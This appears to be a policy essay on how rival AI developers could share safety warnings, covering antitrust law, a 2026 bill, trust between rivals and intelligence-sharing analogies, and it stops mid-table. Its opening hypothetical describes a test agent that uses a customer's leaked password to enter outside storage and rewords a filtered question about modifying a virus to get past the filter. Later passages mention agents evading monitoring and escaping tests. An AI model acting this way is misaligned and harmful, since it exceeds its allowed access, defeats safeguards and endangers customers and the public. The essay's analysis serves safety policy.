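In this hypothetical incident, an agent running on a developer's unreleased model is being tested on laboratory planning and needs a file that isn't in its test environment. It finds a customer's password in a shared log, enters the customer's cloud storage and copies the file. Then it asks another model how to modify a virus. A safety filter blocks the question, so the agent rewords it and gets an answer. Staff conclude that the company's training rewarded agents for finishing tasks but didn't check how they finished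 them.

| Part of the report | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in a test used a password from a log to enter an outside system | The public | Anyone who runs agents can look for the same behaviour |
| The company has removed passwords from its logs | The public | Others can copy the fix |
| Search patterns for finding similar cases, and a short extract from the agent's reasoning | Rival safety teams | They can search their records, and the extract is too short for distillation |
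| How the agent reworded its question | Rival safety teams | They can test their filters, but attackers could use it too |
| The training rewarded finished tasks without checking how agents finished them | Rival safety teams | They may have made the same mistake |
| The exact reward formula and training tasks | Stays inside | These are trade secrets, and rivals can fix the fault without them |
| The answer about the virus | Stays inside | It is dangerous, and rivals don't need it to test a filter |
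| The customer's name and files | Stays inside | They are private, and the company tells the customer directly |
| The model's test score | Stays inside until release | It would reveal a coming product |

Some of the information a developer keeps internal, such as the answer about the virus, might still go to a government body. The public part may seem short on detail, but OpenAI's notice of 21 July 2026 also gave little detail and still prompted Anthropic's search. Answering John Schulman's questions about the agents' reasoning would require the extract meant for rivals.

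The description of the training fault is the hardest part of the warning to categorize. It takes one sentence and could save a rival months of work, so it is both the most useful part and the part a company would be most tempted to withhold. An intelligence analyst who suspected that another agency was withholding similar information could appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The Forum's public descriptions of its agreement mention no such appeal, so the company that had the accident would probably decide alone whether to share the description.

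### The proposal for AI safety institutes

Thurnherr's proposal deals with a similar choice for the British and American AI safety institutes, which exchange findings with their counterparts abroad. She asks whether information could reveal something proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. She uses the answers to sort information into three tiers.

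| Tier | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed test methods, test results for released models | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Company cyber incident reports, results for unreleased models, model weights | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

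Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents in the most restricted tier because they could show an attacker how to steal a model. She allows that less detailed versions might circulate, and dividing each report into parts is a practical way to produce them. Her tiers also account for timing, since a test result becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale.

Her two questions would be too strict for exchanges between rival developers if either one could block a warning. The reworded question about the virus could help an attacker, but rivals need it to protect their own models. It would be better for developers to use the risk of misuse to decide what to withhold from the public, and commercial value to decide what to withhold from rivals. A company would then have to show that a detail was commercially valuable before withholding it from a rival's safety team that needed it.

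## Antitrust law and fear of liability

A developer that wants to share safety information with its rivals must first ask its lawyers whether it may. The lawyers worry most about antitrust law, which bars competitors from working together at their customers' expense. Most safety warnings seem to carry little antitrust risk, but the risk becomes serious when rivals agree on how to respond to a warning, especially if they agree to hold back a product.

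### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways:

- Some conduct is illegal *per se*, which means that courts ban it outright and do not consider the reasons for it. Rivals may not fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less.
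- Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. They look at the facts of each case and weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products.

Courts give little weight to safety arguments under either test. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so a company cannot argue in its defence that competition is too dangerous in its industry.

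A safety benefit can still count in an antitrust case if it gives customers a better product. When Microsoft tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI's chatbot becomes harder to misuse, and a court could probably weigh that in the companies' favour.

Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with agreements between AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Few company lawyers would want to test this, because a defendant that loses a private suit pays three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

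### Four kinds of cooperation

The table applies these rules to four things that rival developers might do. The ratings are rough because the outcome depends on the details of each agreement.

| Act | Antitrust risk | Reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a jailbreak | Low | It improves safeguards and reveals nothing about prices or plans | The companies also agree which customers to ban |
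| Comparing test results | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Each company finds weaknesses it had missed | The results show what a rival will launch, and when |
| Agreeing a common test | Moderate | Courts usually weigh technical standards case by case | The largest companies design a test that smaller ones cannot afford |
| Agreeing to delay a release | High | It resembles an agreement to produce less | The companies add inspections and penalties |

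When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

Most of the legal argument concerns delays. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme:

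- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement and so little legal risk, but a company that pauses alone may simply lose its lead.
- The companies sign a formal agreement. This is more likely to hold, but a court could ban it outright.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

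The terms that make a pause in AI development work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Ordinary warnings could carry a similar risk, because if one developer privately reports a dangerous test result and its rivals then postpone their releases, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to do so.

Companies can face antitrust risk even when they agree to a delay that would help the government. Just Security describes an executive order that asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but none would want to be the only one waiting. If they agreed to wait together, they could be breaking the law.

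### The distillation case

Adversarial distillation is the clearest example of antitrust law holding back cooperation. Google and OpenAI disclosed evidence of it on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. Together, the three companies described Chinese developers using deception to access US models and distilling them on an industrial scale. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress in June that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer releases the copy for anyone to download, nobody can monitor its users or cut them off.

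Meserole also said that US models had been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut this lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cybersecurity skills, where closed models' lead over downloadable ones fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither figure measures how much of the change distillation caused, since Chinese developers also do their own research.

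In April, the press reported on a "rare alliance" of US developers that were sharing information to detect distillation. But Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify it, and Just Security quotes him as saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The three companies had published their evidence almost four months earlier.

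His account and the press reports can both be true. Companies can compare suspicious accounts without agreeing on anything, but countermeasures may require them to act together. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to refuse a suspected customer, that could look like a boycott, and an agreement to limit access to their new models could look like an agreement to produce less.

In September the press again reported close cooperation, but *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) described work on AI safety in general. They do not show that the companies had started to plan joint action against distillation. Meserole had a reason to stress the antitrust obstacle, because he wanted clearer guidance. Still, he was admitting to Congress that his own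 organisation had not discussed an urgent problem, and he is unlikely to have invented that admission.

Developers can avoid part of the antitrust problem by sharing the evidence and letting each company decide alone whether to close an account. Deciding alone does not work for limiting access to new models, because if three companies have similar models and only two restrict access, a Chinese developer can distil the third company's model.

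In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to make it easier for companies to coordinate against distillation. A proposal reported in October would have the standards agency NIST work on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### How Congress protected cybersecurity sharing

Companies had the same fears about sharing computer security information a decade earlier. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that lawyers had been advising firms against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

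The statement described how federal officials would act, but a customer or a state could still sue. In December 2015, 20 months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security suggests that the act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

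AI developers can rely on the 2015 act for some of what they share. If an attacker tries to break into Google's servers to steal a model, the attacker's network address is an ordinary threat indicator. It is less clear whether the act covers jailbreaks. It covers methods of defeating a security control, but it was written for controls that protect computers and data, and a jailbreak may only get a chatbot to say something dangerous. An agent that misbehaves without any attacker is even harder to fit under the act. Felstead sees some merit in reading the act to cover safety research but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

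The act is also temporary. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress renewed it in February, but only to the end of September 2026. A draft AI bill in the House would have extended it through the 2035 fiscal year. According to Roll Call, Congress had not agreed on a long renewal partly because of political objections. Short extensions weaken the act's main benefit, because lawyers have to keep checking whether it is still in force.

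### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

The Justice Department and the FTC also used to publish general advice on cooperation between competitors. Their guidelines of 2000 explained how officials would analyse a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies considered the guidelines outdated and withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

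In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market think tanks were among those who asked for guidance on AI security. Experts were still calling for guidance in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November.

Developers have two other ways to reduce their risk. They can request a business review, in which the Justice Department says how it would treat a specific plan. The answer often takes months, which is too long for an urgent warning but might be acceptable for a permanent channel such as the Forum's. They can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research case by case. Companies that notify the government of their project are also liable only for actual damages if they lose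 an antitrust suit, instead of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements to limit output, and its formal procedure suits a long research project better than a phone call about a jailbreak.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) argues that the law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but not those that share information about AI threats. The bill lists six kinds of risk. The examples below are not from the bill.

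| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese state company trains a hacking model on Claude's answers |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A jailbroken chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen |
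| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An agent shuts down a water system |
| AI makes it much harder for those responsible to monitor, contain or stop it | Agents in a test find a way past their monitoring |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that could lead to one of the risks above | A model trains a successor that its developer cannot control |
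| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to one of the risks above or that benefits one of the four countries | A flaw lets hackers copy a model |

The fourth risk fits the incidents of July 2026 better than any of the Forum's three categories, because it covers an AI system that evades control without help from an attacker. The bill also defines a risk as the "potential" for harm, so it should cover many near misses, though it would not cover an overly flattering chatbot.

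The bill would let companies exchange information or help each other without telling the government. But before delaying or limiting a release together, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would stay secret.

If sued, a company relying on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of its conduct could have any other purpose. This could be hard to prove. If Anthropic explains to Google how to make agents respect restrictions, Google's agents become safer and also easier to sell to banks. The bill requires a company receiving information to use it for security and to have internal controls against other uses, but a plaintiff could still argue that commercial benefits were part of the plan. The company might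 win, but only after an expensive lawsuit.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case. Even if they proved it, a court could stop cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because a pause let a less careful developer take the lead.

The bill helps less against distillation than its sponsors' summary suggests. Its provision on sharing information does not permit boycotts, so a joint decision to refuse a customer might not qualify. The companies could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI, which the provision on delays allows, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

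Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, an earlier version of the proposal from June, would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate delays, whereas the July bill protects the agreements themselves. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version of the July bill and records no step after introduction. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

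### The "wall" before 9/11

FBI officials also once held back information because they thought a law was stricter than it was. Intelligence agents could get permission for a wiretap without evidence of a crime, and judges did not want prosecutors to use this as a shortcut. So in 1995 the attorney general issued procedures for contacts between intelligence agents and prosecutors.

The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood these procedures almost at once. The procedures did not cover contacts between FBI agents, but agents came to believe they could not give wiretap material to colleagues investigating crimes. Later, many believed they could not give those colleagues any intelligence, whatever its source.

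In late August 2001, an FBI agent investigating the bombing of the USS Cole asked to join the search for Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the future 9/11 hijackers. An FBI analyst told him he couldn't because of the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission concluded that he could have joined, because Mihdhar was relevant to the open Cole case and the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent. In 2002, a special appeals court ruled that the original wiretap law had never required the wall.

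AI companies' lawyers have a similar reason to be too strict. Their employers will blame them if they let a safety researcher call a competitor and somebody sues, but nobody will blame them for a warning that the researcher never gave. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious legal teams would not allow "any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary staff at rival companies unless the government gave them guidance or a safe harbour, which is a legal provision that protects defined conduct from liability.

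Correcting the misunderstanding would be harder for AI companies than for the FBI. The attorney general wrote the 1995 procedures and could have explained them to agents. The Justice Department can promise not to sue OpenAI, but OpenAI's customers could still sue.

### A real bar, a misreading or an excuse

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to agreements to delay a release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements. These included Amodei's remark that coordinating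 the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may well lose, but the complaint will make company lawyers who read it more careful about what their executives say to each other.

For warnings about jailbreaks or misbehaving agents, the fear seems more like a misreading of the law. The Forum's members have exchanged such information under existing law since March 2025. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed an exemption to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI称正与Anthropic和谷歌合作应对AI安全问* (2026). Miller, a lawyer in private practice, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

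The Just Security article disagrees and calls antitrust fears a central reason why developers do not cooperate more. It says employees of leading developers often mention their lawyers' concerns in private. Such remarks are hard to check, and the article's authors advised the sponsors of the July bill and support it. The article is more persuasive about the time that legal review takes. A researcher who needs a lawyer's approval for every call will make fewer calls, even if the lawyer always approves.

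Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company that acts alone, so antitrust cannot explain why companies keep quiet when they could speak without any agreement. OpenAI could have published a warning in early July 2026, but its leaders had not yet understood what their agents were doing. Google could have announced its three break-ins as soon as it learned of them, and the damage to its reputation better explains its silence.

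### The case against an exemption

Critics fear that the largest AI companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. If three market leaders agreed that every powerful model must pass a safety test that costs $50 million, they could afford it but a start-up might not, and customers could end up with fewer choices and higher prices. The leaders could also use talks about a dangerous model to learn when their rivals plan to launch, or agree to pause development in the name of safety when they all want to save money.

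Companies in other industries have used safety rules to keep out competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used US safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let its antitrust victory stand. A broad antitrust exemption for safety cooperation might have given the steel companies a defense.

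*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was suspicious of companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His personal view was that they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported similar criticism from the administration.

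Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. The same expert feared that if safety could justify less competition, people would soon use other social goals to justify it too.

These objections are strong against joint delays, which were the subject of Amodei's proposal and the Chamber's question. They are much weaker against sharing warnings, such as a jailbreak or a description of how an agent escaped its test. Such warnings do little to help companies raise prices, and companies can send them to small competitors as well as large ones. The July bill covers both delays and warnings, so opposition to the part on delays could also defeat the part on warnings. Congress could pass the protection for warnings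 separately, and the agencies could issue guidance on warnings without waiting for Congress.

### Other legal risks

Even a complete antitrust exemption would not protect a developer from other kinds of lawsuit. If an agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers can demand the developer's records. Legal advice about the accident is usually protected from disclosure, but the developer may lose that protection if it sends the advice to a rival. If the developer told a rival that it had seen the same behaviour before the accident, the hospital could also use that message to help prove that the developer knew about the danger. The 2015 act protects companies from some lawsuits over the threat indicators they share, but the July bill covers only antitrust.

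Publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, also have duties to investors. US rules require them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Most near misses would not qualify. But a company that tells its rivals an incident was severe will struggle to convince investors later that it was unimportant. The rule against telling some investors before others does not normally apply to a private warning to a competitor's safety team. However, staff who receive such a warning may have to wait until the news is public before trading the sender's shares.

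Sharing can also start the deadline for a legally required report, for instance under state or European law, because a warning to rivals shows when the company knew about an incident. The recipient also takes a risk, because if it searches its own records, as Anthropic did in July 2026, it may find incidents that it then has to report. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on what export controls allow companies to share with each other, and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it voluntarily. A lawyer who is unsure about any of these rules can avoid the risk by advising the company not to share.

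## Trust between rivals

Even after its lawyers approve a warning, a developer still has to decide whether it trusts the rival that will receive it. It needs to believe three things:

- *The rival will not misuse the warning*, for example by showing it to the sender's customers or using the details to improve its own product. In 2025 Anthropic accused OpenAI programmers of using Claude to help build new GPT models, so this worry is not far-fetched.
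- *The rival will not leak it.* Recipients can leak a secret without meaning any harm.
- *The rival will report its own failures in return.* Otherwise the sender pays for sharing and gets nothing back.

In September 2009, a leak nearly ruined the FBI's investigation of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. New York police detectives, who wanted to stop the plot as much as the FBI did, asked an imam about Zazi, and the imam warned him. Foley (2016) notes in *Why inter-agency operations break down* that two more men were later convicted, but several others may have disappeared.

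### When rivals deal with each other repeatedly

In the earlier invented example, a developer lost $40 million by reporting a single failure to a rival. The decision changes if the two companies expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that in every round, which might last a few months, each finds one failure and decides whether to report it. A report has a net cost of c = $40 million to the sender and is worth b = $140 million to the recipient. (For simplicity, the recipient now gets the benefit that it shared with the public in the earlier example.)

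If both companies report, each gains $100 million a round (b − c). A company that withholds its finding saves $40 million that round. But if the other company notices and ends the exchange for good, the company that withheld forgoes the $100 million gain in every later round.

How much that loss matters depends on d, the weight a company places on the next round compared with this one. With d = 0.9, it values $100 million in the next round at $90 million today, and $100 million in the round after that at $81 million. All the later rounds together are worth d × (b − c) / (1 − d). If the other company always notices, sharing lasts as long as this sum is at least c, which simplifies to

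d ≥ c/b = 40/140 ≈ 0.29

So a company could care less than a third as much about the next round as about this one and still share. But rivals will often fail to notice that a company has withheld something. If they notice only with probability p, the condition becomes

c ≤ p × d × (b − c) / (1 − d)

The table shows how high p must be. The middle column assumes that a company discounts the future only because the exchange might end.

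| Weight on the next round (d) | Rounds the company expects, including this one | Lowest p at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.7 | About 3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | Sharing fails even at 100% |

Some people at AI companies may expect one developer to soon build AI so capable that the others cannot catch up. A company that sees an even chance of this happening before the next round has a d of at most 0.5, so it will share only if rivals would notice at least 40 percent of what it withheld. The threat of losing the exchange would therefore be weakest when companies think the most powerful models are close.

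More frequent exchanges would help. Suppose a company sees an even chance that the race will end within a year. Exchanging findings monthly instead of yearly raises d from 0.5 to about 0.94, and p then needs to be only about 2 percent. This works even if the monthly reports are less important, as long as the losses and gains from sharing them shrink in proportion.

Developers have less reason to share findings that nobody else can see, such as near misses in their own tests. If rivals had a 1 percent chance of learning about a withheld finding, the developer would have to expect about 41 rounds for sharing to be worthwhile. At four rounds a year, that is about ten years, which few people in AI would count on.

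The model also assumes that both companies have equally useful things to report. A company with more advanced AI systems will probably encounter new failures first and learn less from its rivals. If it received a useful report in only one round out of three, p would have to be 67 percent even with d = 0.9.

A rival that reports nothing may have found nothing. A company that stops sharing after one round without reports will sometimes punish an honest partner, but if it waits longer, a dishonest partner can withhold more.

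### Inside the National Counterterrorism Center

Analysts from different US agencies work together every day at the National Counterterrorism Center, so it is a good place to study whether repeated contact creates trust. Bridget Nolan, a sociologist, observed her colleagues there for a year while working as a CIA analyst, and interviewed 20 analysts between August and December 2010. Nolan (2018), in *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, says that the centre's deputy director gave her written permission. The centre banned recording devices, so she took notes by hand.

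The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Covering the undercovers* (2013) reports that the CIA rejected Nolan's research proposal, partly over security concerns and partly because the public might not understand it. Nolan resigned and hired a lawyer. In September 2011, five days after the lawyer wrote to the CIA, it approved the proposal with tiny changes.

Nolan found that analysts stayed loyal to their home agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she wrote that the CIA built loyalty partly by emphasising other agencies' weaknesses. The CIA also limited what the centre could see, then blamed it for knowing less. One analyst thought the CIA and the FBI had grown closer because of their "mutual hatred" for the centre.

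Colleagues could also use secrecy rules against each other. One analyst lost access to their own paper when a colleague moved it into a restricted compartment and continued the work alone. Another analyst defined information sharing as "when YOU give ME your data."

Formal channels carried too much information to be useful. Privacy SOS's *Spy agency insiders agree* quotes an analyst who recalled getting perhaps a thousand emails a day at the CIA's counterterrorism centre after the 2001 attacks. People sent "everything to everybody out of self-defense", and recipients could easily miss important messages. Many procedures were also unwritten. Analysts told Nolan that they struggled to find out how to book a flight, and one said that staff wasted 15 minutes setting up video calls in which half the participants turned out to be in the same building.

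These findings help explain why officials relied on personal relationships, as the inspectors general found in 2017. A friend at another agency can say which of a thousand emails matters or explain a procedure that nobody wrote down. A friend is also less likely to take credit for someone else's paper.

Nolan's sample was small, she already knew most of the people in it, and colleagues saw her as a CIA person. Thirteen of the 20 analysts considered the CIA their home. Their complaints about the CIA are therefore more convincing than their low opinion of the centre, which the CIA had taught its staff to look down on.

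### Personal ties and formal routines

Other evidence suggests that people share more readily with those they know. In *New Tools for Collaboration*, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, an NSA officer calls the users of the agency's internal network "a known quantity", unlike the users of a network that links several agencies, although everyone has the same clearances. *How far have we come*, a study based on 49 interviews with people who worked with four state fusion centres and the federal government, found real progress in sharing but concluded that it depended mainly on personal relationships and trust.

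*Reflections on 10 Years*, an article on the CIA's website, says that sharing often works well in task forces and among analysts posted abroad. It attributes this to urgency, a common mission and personal relationships, and adds that analysts in these settings quickly learn what became of their work. AI companies could provide similar feedback with little effort. If Google told Anthropic within a week that a warning had helped it find two similar cases, Anthropic would know that its effort had been worthwhile and that Google was willing to admit its own problems.

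Foley sees a danger in relying on personal ties. Such ties help people work together anywhere, but where agencies have only informal routines, relations between the agencies depend on those ties. He argues that informal routines and divided institutions explain much of the infighting between US agencies. British security agencies have more formal routines, work together more closely and mostly avoid major turf battles.

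Staff at rival AI companies often know each other, because many have worked for the same employers. A researcher can warn a former colleague by phone in minutes, but their companies lose that connection if either of them changes jobs. A start-up whose staff have no friends at OpenAI doesn't get warnings from OpenAI this way. A company could make such contacts more reliable by naming a person and a deputy whom rivals can call at any time, and by holding a short monthly call with each rival even when it has nothing to report.

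### How large the circle should be

People speak more freely in a small group, where they know everyone and can more easily work out who leaked something. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient of a report has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5 percent with five recipients and about 26 percent with 30.

But a small group leaves out developers that also need the warnings. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all start-ups and smaller developers are outside the Frontier Model Forum. These companies may need help most, since those outside the Forum scored much lower than its members in Wang and colleagues' study of voluntary commitments. An accident at one of them could bring new restrictions on all other developers.

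Chinese companies are the hardest to include. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Anthropic would therefore be unwise to trust Moonshot to use long transcripts only for safety. But an agent that escapes from a test in Beijing can attack the same hospitals and software libraries as one that escapes in San Francisco.

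Developers do not have to share all information with the same group. A small group could exchange working jailbreaks and transcript extracts, while a larger one could receive search patterns and descriptions of failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the group also wants to give the wider field safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. A public notice is the simplest way to reach Chinese developers. OpenAI's notice of July 2026 revealed little that a rival could misuse, so OpenAI did not need to trust its readers.

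### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes alliance shows that a small sharing group can last. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use it to share intelligence, especially intercepted communications. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War and a secret agreement the two countries signed in 1946. The agreement made sharing the default, and a country that wanted to withhold something had to tell the other and get its consent.

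In the interview *Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh says that shared interests foster trust, which is one reason American and British sharing is so robust. The alliance's members also listen in on different parts of the world, so each would lose a lot by leaving. And because none of them expects the alliance to end soon, they have good reason to care how their actions now will affect future sharing.

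Members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance can punish each other without breaking it up. When New Zealand refused to let nuclear-armed ships into its ports in the 1980s, the United States sent it less intelligence, but New Zealand remained a member. The alliance also survived Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which exposed British secrets as well as American ones.

AI developers lack much of what holds the Five Eyes together. They all want to avoid a catastrophe, but OpenAI may win customers when Anthropic has an embarrassing incident, while the United States gains nothing when British intelligence fails. Companies are also more likely to fail than countries. Still, developers could copy the Five Eyes rule about exceptions. If a company had to tell its partners "we are withholding one finding about agents, for commercial reasons", it would find it harder to hide how much it kept back.

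### Handling labels

Companies need less trust if they agree on clear rules for passing information on. Computer security teams, for example, use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender labels a message to show how widely it may be shared. The table gives possible uses in AI.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it | An attacker is still inside a developer's network |
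| Amber, strict | Staff at the recipient's company who need it | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Amber | The same staff, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A flaw in software that customers use to run agents |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | Search patterns for agents that evade restrictions |
| Clear | Anyone | A public notice such as OpenAI's |

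A recipient who wants to share a message more widely must ask the sender first, as with originator control in intelligence agencies. Labels mostly prevent honest mistakes. A security engineer at Microsoft who receives a jailbreak marked "amber, strict" knows not to forward it to a contractor, but the label will not stop someone who wants to leak it. To deter leaks, the sender could word each company's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the company that received it.

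The labels do not limit what a recipient may do with the information, so developers would need to add a restriction such as "for safety testing only". They would also need to guard against senders who mark everything red to be safe, as officials do when they classify too much. An expiry date would help; for example, a jailbreak report could start as "amber, strict" and become green 30 days later, once every recipient has had time to fix the problem.

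### Intermediaries and staff exchanges

A neutral intermediary can remove the sender's name before passing a warning on, as confidential reporting bodies in aviation do. This protects the sender's reputation and so lowers the cost of sharing. If anonymity halved the net cost in the invented example to $20 million, a company with d = 0.5 would share if the chance of being caught withholding was at least 17 percent, instead of at least 40 percent.

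However, anonymity makes free-riding harder to spot, so the intermediary has to track who contributes. Anonymity also works poorly in a group of six, where members may recognise a company from the way its agents behave. The Forum could be the intermediary, but it might hesitate to tell a member that it contributes too little.

Staff exchanges can create personal ties, but managers dislike giving up good people. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* reports that the CIA's director had to calm senior deputies in 2003, when the government set up the office that became the National Counterterrorism Center. The deputies feared that losing staff to it would make their own units ineffective. AI companies would also worry that a rival might hire the people they lent. And if Nolan's findings apply to companies, staff on loan will remain loyal to the employer they expect to return to.

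Short visits to investigate one incident, like the one three outside researchers made to OpenAI in 2026, would be easier to arrange. A future team could include a safety researcher from a rival developer, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and report only what the team agreed to release.

### Checking what companies withhold

Labels and intermediaries do little to make a company report its own failures. An outside auditor could compare a company's internal incident records with the warnings it sent and look for serious findings that it withheld. The auditor could check a random sample instead of every record. Suppose it recognises a withheld finding half the time when it sees the record. For a company with d = 0.9, checking 9 percent of the records would be enough to reach the 4 percent chance of discovery that sustains sharing. For a company with d = 0.5, the auditor would have to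 check 80 percent.

The auditor can only check what the company wrote down, so a company might keep poorer records to avoid being caught. Giving the auditor the raw logs of some tests as well would help. Even an honest company's incident list can be incomplete, as Anthropic's was after its first search in July 2026.

If a company expects the race to end soon, a fine would deter it more than the loss of future warnings would, because it would have to pay the fine now. If auditors caught one withheld finding in ten, a fine of $400 million would, on average, cancel out the $40 million a company saves by withholding a finding. But a voluntary body would struggle to collect that much, since a member could leave instead of paying.

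## Why shared platforms go unused

Companies that trust each other still need a shared place to post warnings and staff who check it. US intelligence agencies built several such platforms, and by December 2012 the best known had 188,000 registered users on the top-secret network alone. But most of the CIA staff who answered a survey around that time had never used the agencies' shared messenger, and most had never opened the online workspace built for analysts like them.

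### What the agencies built

| Platform | What it did | Who could enter | What its makers hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
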